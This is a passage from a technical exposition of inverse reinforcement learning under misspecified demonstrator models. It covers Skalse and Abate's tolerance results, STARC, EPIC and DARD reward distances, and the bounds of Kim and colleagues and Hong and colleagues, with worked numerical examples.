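The 70-per-cent demonstrator almost fits this case, but it splits its 70 per cent when two actions tie for best. Suppose the best first action leads to region A, where two of three actions tie for best at every step, and another action leads to region B, where a single action is best at every step. Choosing B is more surprising than choosing A by log(0.70/0.15), or 1.54. But the ties in A add 0.69 of surprise at every later step, which comes to 6.2 after discounting. The learner therefore wrongly infers that B is better. The Boltzmann-rational model, by contrast, tolerates this demonstrator.

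### Behavioural and statistical misspecification

*Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* distinguishes two ways an analysis can be wrong. Behavioural misspecification means the person did not choose as the decision model assumes. Statistical misspecification means the functions used for estimation, such as neural networks, cannot represent the quantities they are meant to estimate.

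The method in that paper first trains a classifier to predict the action from the state, which gives an estimate of π. It then picks one of the many rewards that fit. For this, the user chooses a reference policy μ and specifies the average reward m(s) that μ receives in each state. An anchor action with a known reward is the special case in which μ always takes that action. The method solves a linear equation for a function Q:

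Q(s, a) = log π(a | s) − m(s) + γ E[ Σₐ′ μ(a′ | s′) Q(s′, a′) ]

The reward is then Q(s, a) minus its average under μ in the same state, plus m(s). The paper proves that exactly one reward fits both the behaviour and the specified averages.

If the hiker is Boltzmann-rational, this reward is still wrong. Suppose the true reward on the meadow is 1.19, and we give the method the correct reward for one action in each state: 0 for going to the ridge, 1 for the safe action there, 1.19 for an action on the meadow and 0 for an action in the final state. The method then infers a reward of −0.62 for going to the meadow, when the true reward is 0. This lowers the apparent value of the meadow route from 1.07 to 0.45, so the ridge looks better, even though the inferred reward reproduces the hiker's behaviour perfectly.

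Statistical misspecification is easier to detect and fix than behavioural misspecification. If the classifier cannot distinguish the ridge from the meadow, it will predict the hiker's actions badly there, and we can use a more flexible one. Behavioural misspecification need not cause bad predictions, because the entropy model can fit any policy that gives every action positive probability. The paper's error bounds cover errors in estimating π and Q, and both bound the distance to the reward that the model implies. If the hiker is really Boltzmann-rational, more data only brings the learner closer to the wrong reward.

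*Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) has the same limitation. It assumes that the passing preferences follow the Gumbel distribution and leaves other distributions to future work. Under that assumption, it constructs estimators for quantities that depend on the reward and corrects them for the bias that flexible machine-learning methods introduce.

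Skalse and Abate's theorem implies that even the shape of this distribution matters for the policy ordering. Suppose a person faces separate choices between two actions, and none of the choices affects the future. Suppose also that their passing preferences are normally distributed, with the same spread as the Gumbel ones the learner assumes. If one mistake loses 1 unit of reward and another loses 4, the person makes them 29 per cent and 1.4 per cent of the time. The learner infers losses of 0.89 and 4.28, which makes the second mistake seem 4.8 times as bad as the first, when it is 4 times as bad. This modest error changes the ranking of some policies that trade one mistake against the other, but the learner still identifies the better action in each choice.

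### Comparing the model's tolerance with the other two

Skalse and Abate (2023) concluded that the maximum-causal-entropy model's tolerance for errors lies "somewhere between" that of the Boltzmann-rational model and that of the optimality model. The entropy model does tolerate some errors, so it is more tolerant than the optimality model, which they found tolerates none. But their results do not show that the entropy model tolerates fewer errors than the Boltzmann-rational model.

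If the learned reward must order policies correctly, each model tolerates only a wrong value of its own parameter. If the reward only has to give the right optimal policies, each model tolerates some errors that the other does not. An example for the Boltzmann-rational model is the 70-per-cent demonstrator with evenly split ties, and one for the entropy model is an entropy-maximising demonstrator with a different α.

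We can pair the errors that the two models tolerate one to one, because both models can produce every fully random policy and both leave the same ambiguity about the reward. If we take any demonstrator that the Boltzmann-rational model tolerates and replace each of its policies with the one that the entropy model assigns to the same inferred reward, we get a demonstrator that the entropy model tolerates. Reversing the replacement recovers the original. This works for the policy ordering, for optimal policies, and for any other purpose for which the models are sufficient. The 2024 paper does not repeat the ranking in its conclusions and describes both models as tolerating several kinds of error.

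The Boltzmann-rational model has a practical advantage when we need only the optimal policies, because we can check its condition one state at a time.

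## The optimality model

A learner that assumes an optimal demonstrator tolerates no errors, even if it needs only the optimal policies. This model keeps only the information about which actions are best, so every error changes the answer.

### Which optimal actions the demonstrator takes

A demonstrator model has to return one policy for each reward, but several policies can be optimal for it. Skalse and Abate therefore look only at which actions the demonstrator takes and ignore how often, since how someone divides their choices among equally good actions would not normally tell us anything about the reward.

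An optimality model is any function that returns, for each state, a non-empty set of optimal actions. For the reward (1, 1, 0), it can return the first action, the second or both. We call the model full if it always returns every optimal action, and partial if it sometimes leaves one out.

Only the full model identifies the optimal policies. To prove this, suppose that a partial model leaves out an optimal action for some reward R₁. The actions it returns for R₁ are exactly the optimal actions for some other reward R₂. If the model returns the same actions for R₂, the learner cannot tell R₁ from R₂, although their optimal policies differ. If it returns fewer, we repeat the argument with R₂ in place of R₁. The sets cannot shrink forever, because each state must keep at least one action, so the model eventually returns the same actions for two rewards with different optimal policies.

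No version recovers the policy ordering either, except the full model in a world with one state and two actions. With 10 states and 4 actions, for example, each state has 15 non-empty sets of actions, so the model has 15¹⁰ (about 577 billion) possible outputs. There are infinitely many policy orderings, so some output must fit more than one. Skalse and Abate left out the exception for one state and two actions in 2023 and added it in 2024.

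### Why the full model tolerates no error

Two rewards give the same output under the full model exactly when they have the same optimal policies. Changing a reward without changing its optimal policies therefore never changes the output, so the composition rule gives back only the full model, and there is no error to tolerate. The same argument applies to the policy ordering in the one-state, two-action world, where two rewards order policies the same way exactly when they have the same optimal policies.

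In the three-action world, the full model has seven possible outputs, one for each group of optimum-equivalent rewards. If the demonstrator's behaviour differs at all from the model's output for the true reward, the learner infers a reward from the wrong group. The Boltzmann-rational model has infinitely many policies for most of these groups. It tolerates some errors because its policies carry extra information about features of the reward that do not affect which actions are optimal.

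The full model tolerates some errors if we use it to find the best action in only some situations. The commuter from earlier should take the bus in the rain and cycle on dry days. If we want to know only what is best in the rain, the model tolerates any mistake on dry days, because we don't use its output for those days.

### One mistake, and one habit

Suppose the commuter makes a single mistake and takes the bus on dry days too. The learner infers that the bus is always best, but always taking the bus returns 5 less than the optimal policy, as we calculated earlier.

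A rare mistake can do as much damage as a constant one. If the commuter takes the bus on only 1 per cent of dry days, the learner records both actions and infers that they are equally good, so always taking the bus looks optimal. More data makes this error more likely, because the learner has the right answer only until the mistake first appears. After 1,000 dry days, the chance that it has not yet appeared is 0.004 per cent. A Boltzmann-rational demonstrator takes every action sometimes, so the learner would eventually conclude that all policies are equally good.

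One remedy is to keep only the most frequent actions in each state. With enough data, the learner then finds the right optimal policies whenever the demonstrator's most frequent actions are exactly the optimal ones. This is also the main condition for the Boltzmann-rational model. The tolerance comes from the filtering, which removes the mistakes before the learner applies the optimality model.

A demonstrator who always picks the same one of two equally good actions makes no mistake, but the full model does not tolerate this habit either. With true reward (1, 1, 0), the learner may infer that only the first action is optimal. This is harmless for someone who just wants a good policy, because as long as the demonstrator takes only optimal actions, every policy that is optimal under the inferred reward is also optimal under the true one. The error matters if the first action later becomes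 unavailable, because the inferred reward might be (1, 0, 0.5), which ranks the third action above the second.

A learner given the partial model that matches this habit can make a worse recommendation than one that wrongly assumes the full model. Suppose the learner knows that the demonstrator always takes whichever optimal action comes first on a list. When it observes the first action, every reward that makes this action at least as good as the others fits, including (0, 0, 0), under which all policies are optimal. It could therefore recommend the third action, while a learner that assumes the full model recommends the first. This is consistent with the earlier result that a wrong model cannot succeed where the right one fails, because that result concerns identifying the whole set of optimal policies, which neither learner can do reliably here.

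### What "no tolerance" does not mean

Tolerance fails if the demonstrator deviates for even one reward, but the learner still interprets the demonstrator correctly for every other reward. With the full model, the learner is wrong for exactly the rewards where the demonstrator's set of actions differs from the optimal set. If people deviate for rewards that have a total probability of 5 per cent, the learner is wrong about the optimal policies 5 per cent of the time.

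The model tolerates no errors even if we know that the true reward belongs to some smaller set. If the demonstrator deviates from the model for one reward in the set, either no reward in the set fits the behaviour, or one that fits has different optimal policies from the true reward and so orders policies differently. This holds even when the restriction makes the full model informative enough to recover the ordering, for instance when we know that exactly one of the three actions has a positive reward and the others have none.

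Allowing a small error in the policy ordering does not help either. Skalse and Abate prove that, except with one state and two actions, the full model tolerates no demonstrator when the allowed error is below some positive threshold. This holds for any STARC distance (which we define in the next section) used to measure the error. The threshold is the largest distance between two rewards with the same optimal policies. In the three-action world, it is about 0.87 on Skalse and Abate's standard distance, which runs from 0 to 1.

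### Assuming that mistakes are bounded

Another response is to assume that the demonstrator is only close to optimal, and to return every reward that fits the demonstrations instead of choosing one. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Sub-optimal Experts* (2024) adds suboptimal experts to an optimal one and finds that they sometimes shrink this feasible set of rewards and sometimes leave it unchanged. Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026) use no optimal expert in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*.

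The user specifies a bound ε for each demonstrator on how much return they lose compared with an optimal policy. To give ε a fixed scale, Kim and colleagues require rewards to be non-negative and to add up to 1 over all states and actions, and they multiply returns by 1 − γ. The feasible set contains every reward under which all the demonstrators stay within their bounds. These conditions are linear, so a standard solver can search the set. Adding a demonstrator can shrink the set but not enlarge it.

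The demonstrator in this example chooses the first action 70 per cent of the time and each of the others 15 per cent. The true reward (1, 0.5, 0) becomes (0.67, 0.33, 0) on this scale, and the demonstrator loses 0.15. The table shows which rewards are feasible if the user declares the correct bound of 0.15, and which are feasible if the user declares 0.10.

| Reward | Demonstrator's loss | Feasible with ε = 0.15 | Feasible with ε = 0.10 |
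|---|---|---|---|
| (0.67, 0.33, 0), the true reward | 0.15 | Yes | No |
| (0.20, 0.40, 0.40) | 0.14 | Yes | No |
| (0.30, 0.35, 0.35) | 0.035 | Yes | Yes |
| (0.33, 0.33, 0.33) | 0 | Yes | Yes |

With the correct bound, the set contains the true reward but also rewards under which the demonstrator's favourite action is the worst. With the bound that is too small, the set excludes the true reward and still contains a reward under which the wrong action is best.

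Several demonstrators can narrow the set much further. Kim and colleagues measure success by how much the truly optimal policy could lose under any reward in the set. They prove that this loss is small if some mixture of the demonstrators behaves almost optimally and has a small declared bound. Their other guarantee needs no demonstrator who is close to optimal. Consider a wrong reward under which the truly optimal policy loses more than δ. To rule it out, the theorem requires a demonstrator and a reference reward that makes the truly optimal policy optimal, with two properties:

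- Under the reference reward, the demonstrator's loss is within δ of its bound ε.
- The truly optimal policy's lead over the demonstrator is larger under the wrong reward than under the reference reward.

Under the wrong reward, the demonstrator's loss equals the truly optimal policy's loss plus the amount by which that policy outperforms the demonstrator. This sum is more than δ + (ε − δ) = ε, so the wrong reward violates the bound. The guarantee therefore needs bounds that are nearly exact as well as true.

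A measured loss of zero means only that the truly optimal policy is optimal under every reward in the set, and other policies may be optimal too. The constant reward in the last row of the table makes all policies optimal, and it is feasible whatever the demonstrators do. To avoid such rewards, Kim and colleagues choose the feasible reward that most favours the demonstrators over a baseline policy, which the user has to know or assume is much worse.

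The method was tested in a 20-by-20 grid with 20 portals, where demonstrators ignore any portal they do not know about. The comparison method fits a single reward to all the demonstrations using a maximum-entropy model. The table gives the average loss of the truly optimal policy under the inferred reward, so lower is better.

| Demonstrators | Method | Loss with 1 demonstrator | Loss with 20 demonstrators |
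|---|---|---|---|
| Each knows one more portal than the last | Feasible set | 0.428 | 0.002 |
| Each knows one more portal than the last | Maximum entropy | 0.594 | 0.330 |
| Each knows one different portal | Feasible set | 0.389 | 0.043 |
| Each knows one different portal | Maximum entropy | 0.564 | 0.550 |

The last two rows are more impressive because none of those demonstrators is close to optimal. In a second experiment, five simulated demonstrators could each use one of five arithmetic tools, and Kim and colleagues trained a small language model to score answers. The model scored the optimal answer above a nearly optimal one 64 per cent of the time with one demonstrator and 75 per cent with all five. The maximum-entropy method averaged 32 per cent, worse than guessing.

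All of this is consistent with Skalse and Abate's theorem. If the bounds are true, the learner's assumption is correct, so there is no misspecification to tolerate. The method's guarantee is also weaker, because it does not include identifying all the optimal policies. If a bound is too small, the assumption is false and the set can exclude the true reward, as in the example. A bound that is too large is safer, but it leaves more wrong rewards in the set.

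Kim and colleagues acknowledge that users may not know the bounds. They suggest starting with loose bounds and tightening them while monitoring performance on validation data and how badly the learned reward violates the constraints. But the demonstrations alone cannot show that a bound is too small, because the constant reward satisfies every bound, even zero. The user needs other evidence of how much the demonstrators lose under the reward that the learner is trying to find.

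## STARC distances and tolerance up to a given error

Exact equivalence treats very different failures alike. The learner that wrongly assumed Gumbel-distributed preferences inferred losses of 0.89 and 4.28 from two mistakes whose true losses were 1 and 4. By the standard of exact equivalence, this is as much a failure as inferring that both mistakes were improvements. To tell such cases apart, we need a distance between rewards.

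The Euclidean distance between two reward functions is a poor measure of how differently they rank policies. The rewards (1, 0.5, 0) and (100, 50, 0) rank all policies identically but are 111 apart. The rewards (0.01, 0.005, 0) and (−0.01, −0.005, 0) rank all policies in opposite orders but are only 0.02 apart.

In *STARC*, Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023) also criticise two common practical checks. One tests the inferred reward on held-out data, but an agent that optimises the reward will move into situations the data do not cover. The other trains a policy on the inferred reward and scores it under the true one. This takes a lot of computation, and a bad score may result from poor training. They propose a family of distances called STARC, for "standardised reward comparison".

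### Bounding the regret from above and below

Let R₁ be the true reward and R₂ the inferred one. Suppose someone switches from policy π₁ to a policy π₂ that is at least as good under R₂. The regret is the true return lost, J₁(π₁) − J₁(π₂). Because the regret scales with R₁, we divide it by the difference between the highest and lowest true returns. The worst-case regret is the largest value of this fraction over all such switches.

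For example, let R₁ be (1, 0.5, 0) and R₂ be (1, 0, 0) in the three-action world with γ = 0.9. The second and third actions are equally good under R₂, so the learner might switch from always taking the second to always taking the third. The true return then falls from 5 to 0, which is half the full range of 10. No other permitted switch loses more, so the worst-case regret is 0.5.

A distance d is sound if there is a constant U such that every permitted switch satisfies

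J₁(π₁) − J₁(π₂) ≤ U · (max J₁ − min J₁) · d(R₁, R₂)

It is complete if there is a positive constant L such that, for every pair of rewards, some permitted switch loses at least

L · (max J₁ − min J₁) · d(R₁, R₂)

Completeness also requires the distance between two rewards to be zero if each reward gives all policies the same return, since the inequality does not constrain that case.

Soundness means that a small distance guarantees a small regret, and completeness means that a large distance always indicates that large regret is possible. A useful distance needs both properties. A distance that is 0 for order-equivalent rewards and 1 for all others is sound, because the worst-case regret never exceeds 1, but it gives no more information than the yes-or-no test. A distance that is always 0 is complete, but it cannot distinguish between any rewards.

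### Building the distance in three steps

Shaping, redistribution and positive scaling are the only changes that preserve the policy ordering, so a STARC distance first removes all three.

**Canonicalise.** The first step replaces each reward with a standard representative of all the rewards that differ from it by shaping and redistribution. One method, value-adjusted levelling, uses any fixed policy π:

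c(R)(s, a, s′) = E[ R(s, a, S′) − Vπ(s) + γVπ(S′) ]

Here Vπ(s) is the expected return from state s under π, and the expectation is over the next state S′. The result is the expected gain from taking action a once and then following π, compared with following π from the start. Shaping with a potential Φ lowers Vπ(s) by Φ(s), which cancels the terms that the shaping added. Averaging over next states removes the effect of redistribution.

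If π chooses each of the three actions with equal probability, its return under (1, 0.5, 0) is 5. Levelling subtracts 5 from each reward and adds back 0.9 × 5, which gives (0.5, 0, −0.5). The same calculation turns (1, 0, 0) into (0.67, −0.33, −0.33).

Another method picks the representative with the smallest Euclidean length. There is exactly one, because the rewards that differ only by shaping and redistribution form a flat set, which has a single point closest to the origin. In the three-action world, this method also subtracts the average reward, so it gives the same two results.

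We then **normalise** each canonicalised reward by dividing it by its length, which removes positive scaling. The lengths here are 0.71 and 0.82. If a canonicalised reward is zero, we leave it as zero.

The last step is to measure the distance between the results. For their standard distance, Skalse and Abate use the smallest-length representative and half the Euclidean distance, which gives a value from 0 to 1. If the angle between two canonicalised rewards is θ, this distance is sin(θ/2). For example, (1, 0.5, 0) and (1, 0, 0) canonicalise to (0.5, 0, −0.5) and (0.67, −0.33, −0.33). The angle between these is 30 degrees, so the distance is 0.26.

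We can now measure the errors of a learner that assumes Boltzmann rationality with β = 1. All four demonstrators below have the true reward (1, 0.5, 0).

| Demonstrator | Inferred reward | Distance from the true reward | Worst-case regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boltzmann-rational with β = 2 | (2, 1, 0) | 0 | 0 |
| Makes a random mistake 10 per cent of the time | (2.89, 0, 0) | 0.26 | 0.50 |
| Takes the second action out of habit | (0.98, 1.10, 0) | 0.31 | 0.55 |
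| Often takes the worst action | (0.22, −1.39, 0) | 0.66 | 0.93 |

The last demonstrator has the largest distance, even though the learner identifies the best action. Under the inferred reward, taking the first action 86 per cent of the time and the second 14 per cent is no better than always taking the third, although the true returns of these policies are 9.3 and 0. The habitual demonstrator has a smaller distance, but the learner gets the best action wrong. Someone who is sure of finding the optimal policy for the inferred reward should therefore check the optimal policies directly, because the distance also takes every intermediate policy into account.

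The distance is also larger for the serious errors in earlier examples than for the mild ones. When two situations arise equally often whatever the agent does, and each offers two actions, the distance depends only on the angle between the list of true gaps and the list of inferred gaps. For the clerk with a checklist, whose true gaps were 1 and 1.5 and whose inferred gaps were 2 and 1.5, the distance is 0.17. It is only 0.02 for the person with normally distributed preferences.

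### Why all sound and complete distances agree up to constants

The soundness proof in the STARC paper starts from the two standardised rewards. If they differ by at most x on every transition, any policy's returns under the two differ by at most x + γx + γ²x + …, or x/(1 − γ). If π₂ is at least as good as π₁ under one reward, it can be worse under the other by at most twice this amount. Multiplying this bound by the length of the canonicalised true reward converts it to the original scale. That length is at most a constant times the range of true returns, because both are norms on the same finite-dimensional space, and any two such norms agree up to constant factors.

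The geometry of occupancy measures explains completeness. The set of these measures has some width in every direction in which canonicalised rewards can point. So if two canonicalised rewards point in different directions, we can find two policies with equal value under the inferred reward but different values under the true one. The loss from choosing the worse policy approaches zero only as the angle between the rewards does.

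Now suppose that d and d′ are both sound and complete. The worst-case regret is at least L · d(R₁, R₂) and at most U′ · d′(R₁, R₂), where L is the constant for d and U′ the one for d′. Hence d is at most U′/L times d′, and the same argument gives a bound the other way. (If all policies tie under R₁, we swap the two rewards. If they tie under both, both distances are zero by definition.)

In the three-action world, the worst-case regret is always between 1 and 2.31 times the standard distance, unless all policies are equally good under one of the rewards. These constants differ between environments. Skalse and colleagues conclude that we should not expect to improve substantially on STARC distances, but the choice among them still matters. If we level with the policy that always takes the third action, the distance in the running example is 0.23 instead of 0.26. In larger worlds, which of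 two inferred rewards is closer to the true one can depend on which STARC distance we use.

### EPIC and DARD

Gleave and colleagues introduced an earlier distance, EPIC (equivalent-policy invariant comparison), in 2020. It removes shaping from each reward function by averaging rewards over a fixed distribution of states and actions, then computes √((1 − ρ)/2), where ρ is the correlation between the two resulting functions. This equals half the Euclidean distance between those functions after normalisation, so EPIC normalises and compares rewards much as the standard STARC distance does. But EPIC does not use the transition function, so it cannot remove redistribution.

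Suppose a person chooses one of three actions, and a fair coin toss then determines the next state and adds 10 to the reward or subtracts 10. One person's rewards for the actions themselves are (1, 0.5, 0), and another's are (0, 0.5, 1). These two people rank all policies in opposite orders, so the worst-case regret is 1. With uniform distributions, the EPIC distance between their rewards is only 0.04, because the coin toss accounts for most of the variation in both. If the toss adds or subtracts 100 instead, the distance falls to 0.004, so no constant U can make EPIC sound. Conversely, two people with the same rewards for the actions but opposite rewards for the coin toss rank all policies identically, yet their EPIC distance is almost 1 when the toss adds or subtracts 10.

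EPIC has a regret bound, but it is relative to the Euclidean length of the true reward instead of the range of returns. In the coin example, most of that length comes from the coin, which no policy can influence. However, the bound holds for every transition function, which is useful if we do not know where the reward will be used.

Wulfe and colleagues introduced DARD (dynamics-aware reward distance) in 2022. It uses the transition function when averaging, but they also designed it to remove only shaping. It can depend on the rewards of impossible transitions. In the STARC paper's example, the world moves through three states in a fixed cycle whatever the agent does. Two rewards are zero along the cycle and differ only on transitions that never occur. Their DARD distance is positive, although every policy has zero return under both. Wulfe and colleagues did not prove a regret bound for DARD.

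### How well the distances predicted regret in 2023

Skalse and colleagues compared 223 measures on 49,152 pairs of rewards in random worlds with 32 states, four actions and γ = 0.95. They calculated each measure's correlation with regret. With Euclidean norms in the last two steps, the correlation was 0.778 for EPIC, 0.782 for DARD and 0.856 for value-adjusted levelling. Levelling beat EPIC's canonicalisation in 40 of the 42 combinations of norm and final measure.

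The choice of norms also affected the correlations. Replacing the Euclidean norm with a sum of absolute values raised the correlation for levelling to 0.873, while one choice based on the largest absolute value lowered the correlation for EPIC's canonicalisation to 0.052. The experiment measured regret only for optimal policies, so the correlations do not directly test the worst-case bounds, which cover all pairs of policies.

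A second experiment used Reacher, a simulated robot arm that has to reach a target. Its states and actions are continuous, so the distances have to be estimated from samples. The table compares four rewards with the original. This experiment did not halve the final distance, so the largest possible distance is 2.

| Reward compared with the original | Expected distance | Estimated distance |
|---|---|---|
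| The original with random shaping | 0 | 0.90 |
| A less important second target added | Small | 1.26 |
| Random | About 1.41 | 1.38 |
| The original with its sign reversed | 2 | 1.71 |

The estimates put the four rewards in the right order, but the first estimate is 0.90, even though that reward ranks all policies exactly as the original does. Skalse and colleagues suggest that the noise in the samples adds up because the calculation sums absolute values. An estimate like this can help us choose between two inferred rewards, but it cannot show that either is close to the true reward.

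### Tolerance up to ε

To allow a small error in the inferred reward, Skalse and Abate change two of the four conditions for tolerance. Correctness requires that if f(R₁) = g(R₂), the distance between R₁ and R₂ is at most ε. Sufficiency requires the same bound if f(R₁) = f(R₂). Coverage and difference do not change. If the distance is a STARC distance and ε = 0, the new definition is the same as the earlier definition of tolerance with respect to the policy ordering.

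Several earlier results become weaker because errors add up. Two rewards that are each within ε of a third can be 2ε apart, whereas exact equivalence is transitive.

| With exact equivalence | With an allowed error of ε |
|---|---|
| If f tolerates g, a learner that knew g would also succeed | A learner that knew g could be wrong by up to 2ε |
| Tolerance is mutual if f and g can produce the same policies | g tolerates f, but only up to 2ε |
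| If f is sufficient, altering each reward to an equivalent one gives a model that f tolerates, unless the model is f itself | Altering each reward by at most ε gives a model that f tolerates up to 2ε |
| If f covers g but does not tolerate it, the failure carries over to anything we compute from their outputs | The same |

The first row means a wrong model can now do better than the right one. Suppose that two rewards are 2ε apart and that g gives both the same policy. If f assigns this policy only to a reward halfway between them, a learner that assumes f is never off by more than ε, whereas a learner that correctly assumes g may pick the wrong reward and be off by 2ε.

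The other direction of the composition rule survives. If f tolerates g up to ε, we can still write g = f ∘ t for some t that moves each reward by at most ε. (Skalse and Abate say that this can fail, but the earlier proof still works, since it uses only coverage and correctness.)

The extra error disappears for the Boltzmann-rational and maximum-causal-entropy models, because any two rewards that lead to the same policy have distance zero. If f is one of these models, it tolerates g up to ε exactly when g ≠ f and g = f ∘ t for some t that moves every reward by at most ε.

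Skalse and Abate also describe all such functions t for ε below 0.5 on their standard distance. Before and after the main alteration, t may apply any mixture of shaping, redistribution and positive scaling. The main alteration, t₂, must satisfy

‖R − t₂(R)‖ ≤ ‖c(R)‖ · sin(2 arcsin ε)

where the bars denote Euclidean length. A distance of ε corresponds to an angle of 2 arcsin ε, and the shortest change that turns a vector through an acute angle θ is sin θ times its length. For small ε, the limit is about 2ε times the length of the canonicalised reward. (The formula in Skalse and Abate (2024), *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, has ε/2 in place of ε, which does not match the halved distance.)

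In the running example, the angle is 30 degrees and the canonicalised reward has length 0.71, so the limit is 0.35. Changing (1, 0.5, 0) to (1, 0.25, 0.25) reaches this limit. Subtracting 0.25 from each reward and rescaling then gives (1, 0, 0), the reward at distance 0.26.

In the three-action world, we subtract the average from the demonstrator's three log-probabilities and from the three true rewards. A Boltzmann-rational learner tolerates the demonstrator up to ε if the angle between the two resulting vectors is at most 2 arcsin ε for every true reward. For a demonstrator who makes a random mistake 10 per cent of the time and splits ties evenly, the angle is 30 degrees when the true reward is (1, 0.5, 0). It is almost 60 degrees when the true reward is (1, 0.99, 0), because the learner infers (2.89, 0, 0) in both cases. The learner therefore tolerates this demonstrator up to 0.5 but not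 up to any smaller error.

### A small change in behaviour can reverse the inferred reward

When the demonstrator's policy is always close to what the learner's model f predicts, the inferred reward is guaranteed to be close to the true one only if f maps distant rewards to distant policies. Skalse and Abate prove that the reward error stays within ε for every deviation of at most δ from the predicted policy, among policies that f can produce, if and only if any two rewards more than ε apart lead to policies more than δ apart. If two rewards violate this condition, a demonstrator with the first could act as f predicts for the second, and the learner could then infer the second.

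They then prove that no continuous model meets this condition on the standard STARC distance for any ε below 1 and any positive δ, if we measure differences between policies by Euclidean distance or something similar. This result applies to both softmax models because they are continuous.

The proof uses rewards close to zero. A Boltzmann-rational person with β = 1 and reward (0.01, 0.005, 0) takes the three actions 33.50, 33.33 and 33.17 per cent of the time. With reward (0, 0.005, 0.01), the first and last percentages swap. The distance between the rewards is 1, the maximum, but the behaviour hardly changes. We can make the change in behaviour as small as we like by shrinking the rewards further. Sampling noise can have the same effect as a real change, because the policy that a learner estimates from finite data is always slightly wrong.

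Skalse and Abate acknowledge that people are unlikely to have such rewards. Fixing the reward's Euclidean length is not enough to exclude them, because the result in *Quantifying the Sensitivity* still applies if the set of possible rewards contains every reward of one fixed length. For example, adding 0.57 to each value in the rewards above gives (0.58, 0.575, 0.57) and (0.57, 0.575, 0.58). Both now have a length of about 1, but almost all of it comes from the added constant, which does not change the behaviour or the distance.

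A lower limit on the length of the canonicalised reward would exclude these pairs. We would also need an upper limit, because a person with reward (100, 50, 0) and one with (100, 0, 50) both take the first action almost every time, although their rewards are 0.5 apart. With both limits, each softmax model guarantees any chosen error ε for some positive δ, because a continuous one-to-one function on a closed and bounded set has a continuous inverse. But δ may be tiny, and the person's actual reward has to lie within the limits.

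Errors about the environment can also cause large distances, as Skalse and Abate show separately for a slightly wrong transition function or discount factor.

### A more optimistic bound

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, reach a more hopeful conclusion. Their reward function has parameters θ, and their learner chooses the θ that makes the observed actions most likely. They measure the error in the demonstrator model by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the average, over the demonstrator's actions, of the logarithm of each action's true probability divided by the probability the model gives it.

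Hong and colleagues first give a negative result for continuous actions. For any data set and any assumed model, they construct a demonstrator who is arbitrarily close to the model in every state and for every reward. Each observed action is the most likely one for this demonstrator, but the squared error in the inferred parameters is more than half its largest possible value. The construction changes the probabilities only at the actions in the data, and they consider it too contrived to be likely in practice.

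Their main result is an upper bound. If θ∗ is the true parameter list and θ̃ the inferred one, then

E[ ‖θ̃ − θ∗‖² ] ≤ (2/c) · E[ KL(π∗ ‖ π̃) ]

Here π∗ is the demonstrator's policy and π̃ is the policy that the assumed model predicts for the true reward. The left side averages over data sets, and the right side averages over the states the demonstrator visits. A better model of the demonstrator therefore gives a smaller bound on the reward error.

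The constant c comes from an assumption called strong log-concavity. For both policies, the logarithm of each action's probability, as a function of θ, must curve downwards at a rate of at least c everywhere. So once increasing a parameter starts to make an action less likely, increasing it further can never make that action more likely. A Boltzmann-rational choice among three actions satisfies the assumption if we fix one reward and bound the other two. If we fix none of the rewards, adding the same constant to all three leaves the probabilities unchanged, so their logarithms have no curvature in that direction. Hong and colleagues give a simple navigation task that violates the assumption, and they warn that relying on the bound where the assumption fails could lead to catastrophically bad inferences.

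They also bound the divergence for demonstrators who are wrong about the transition function or discount the future differently. For the discount factor, the bound is

2 |A| Rₘₐₓ |γ̃ − γ∗| / ((1 − γ̃)(1 − γ∗))

where |A| is the number of actions, Rₘₐₓ is the largest possible absolute reward, and γ̃ and γ∗ are the assumed and true discount factors. With five actions, rewards of at most 1 and discount factors of 0.90 and 0.89, this is about 9. A divergence of 9 would mean that the demonstrator's actions are typically 8,000 times as likely as the model predicts, so the bound guarantees very little even for this small error.

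Skalse and Abate argue that log-concavity is an opaque condition, and that Hong and colleagues do not establish whether it usually holds. They also point out that their analysis assumes only one reward best fits the data, which is rarely true. Finally, they reject Euclidean distance as a measure of error because it can be small for rewards that disagree completely.

Hong and colleagues anticipated much of this. They treat reward ambiguity as a separate problem and say that future work could use a better distance. They chose not to measure performance because people often infer a reward for use in a new environment, and some environments greatly amplify even small disagreements.

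The rewards (0.01, 0.005, 0) and (0, 0.005, 0.01) show how both sides can be right. They are only 0.014 apart in Euclidean distance, so mistaking one for the other is a small error by Hong and colleagues' measure, but it is the largest possible error in STARC distance. If we know β, the scale of the inferred reward is meaningful, and the small Euclidean distance correctly indicates that little is at stake, because the best and worst policies differ by only 0.1 in return. If we do not know β, the same behaviour could come from someone who cares a great deal but chooses unreliably, and for that person getting the order backwards is a serious error.

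Hong and colleagues also tested how the reward error depends on the model error. In small grid worlds, simulated people underestimated how often their moves would go astray, or cared too little about the future. In Lunar Lander, a game in which players land a spacecraft, some simulated players misjudged the effect of engine power and others were still learning. Hong and colleagues also trained a policy to imitate ten human players, who tended to misjudge gravity and crash too early, and gave the learner models ranging from near-optimal play to this imitation. In all tests, a smaller model error went with a smaller reward error, and small model errors never led to large reward errors.

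These results are encouraging, but the learner had to infer only one number each time, either the reward for reaching the goal in the grid worlds or the position of the landing pad in Lunar Lander. This restriction rules out most of the alternative rewards that make the general problem hard.

### Choosing a central reward

Choosing a central reward among those that fit can halve the worst-case error. This makes no difference in the softmax models, where all the fitting rewards are at distance zero from each other, but it can help a lot in the optimality model.

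If the demonstrator always takes the first of three actions, its behaviour fits any reward that makes that action the only best one. Once canonicalised, these rewards span an angle of almost 120 degrees, from just short of (1, 1, 0) to just short of (1, 0, 1). A learner that picks a reward near either end could be wrong by almost 0.87. Choosing (1, 0, 0), which is in the middle, keeps the error below 0.5 because it is less than 60 degrees from every other fitting reward.

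Kim and colleagues use a related method for their own sets of fitting rewards. They credit Lazzati and Metelli with a closed formula for the centroid, or average, of the set.

Choosing a central reward limits the learner's error only if the true reward is in the set. Suppose the true reward is (1, 0.5, 0), but the demonstrator always takes the second action out of habit. The learner then looks for rewards that make the second action best, and the central one is (0, 1, 0). This is 0.71 away from the true reward, above the limit of 0.5 that would hold if the demonstrator were optimal.

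## Demonstrator models beyond the standard three

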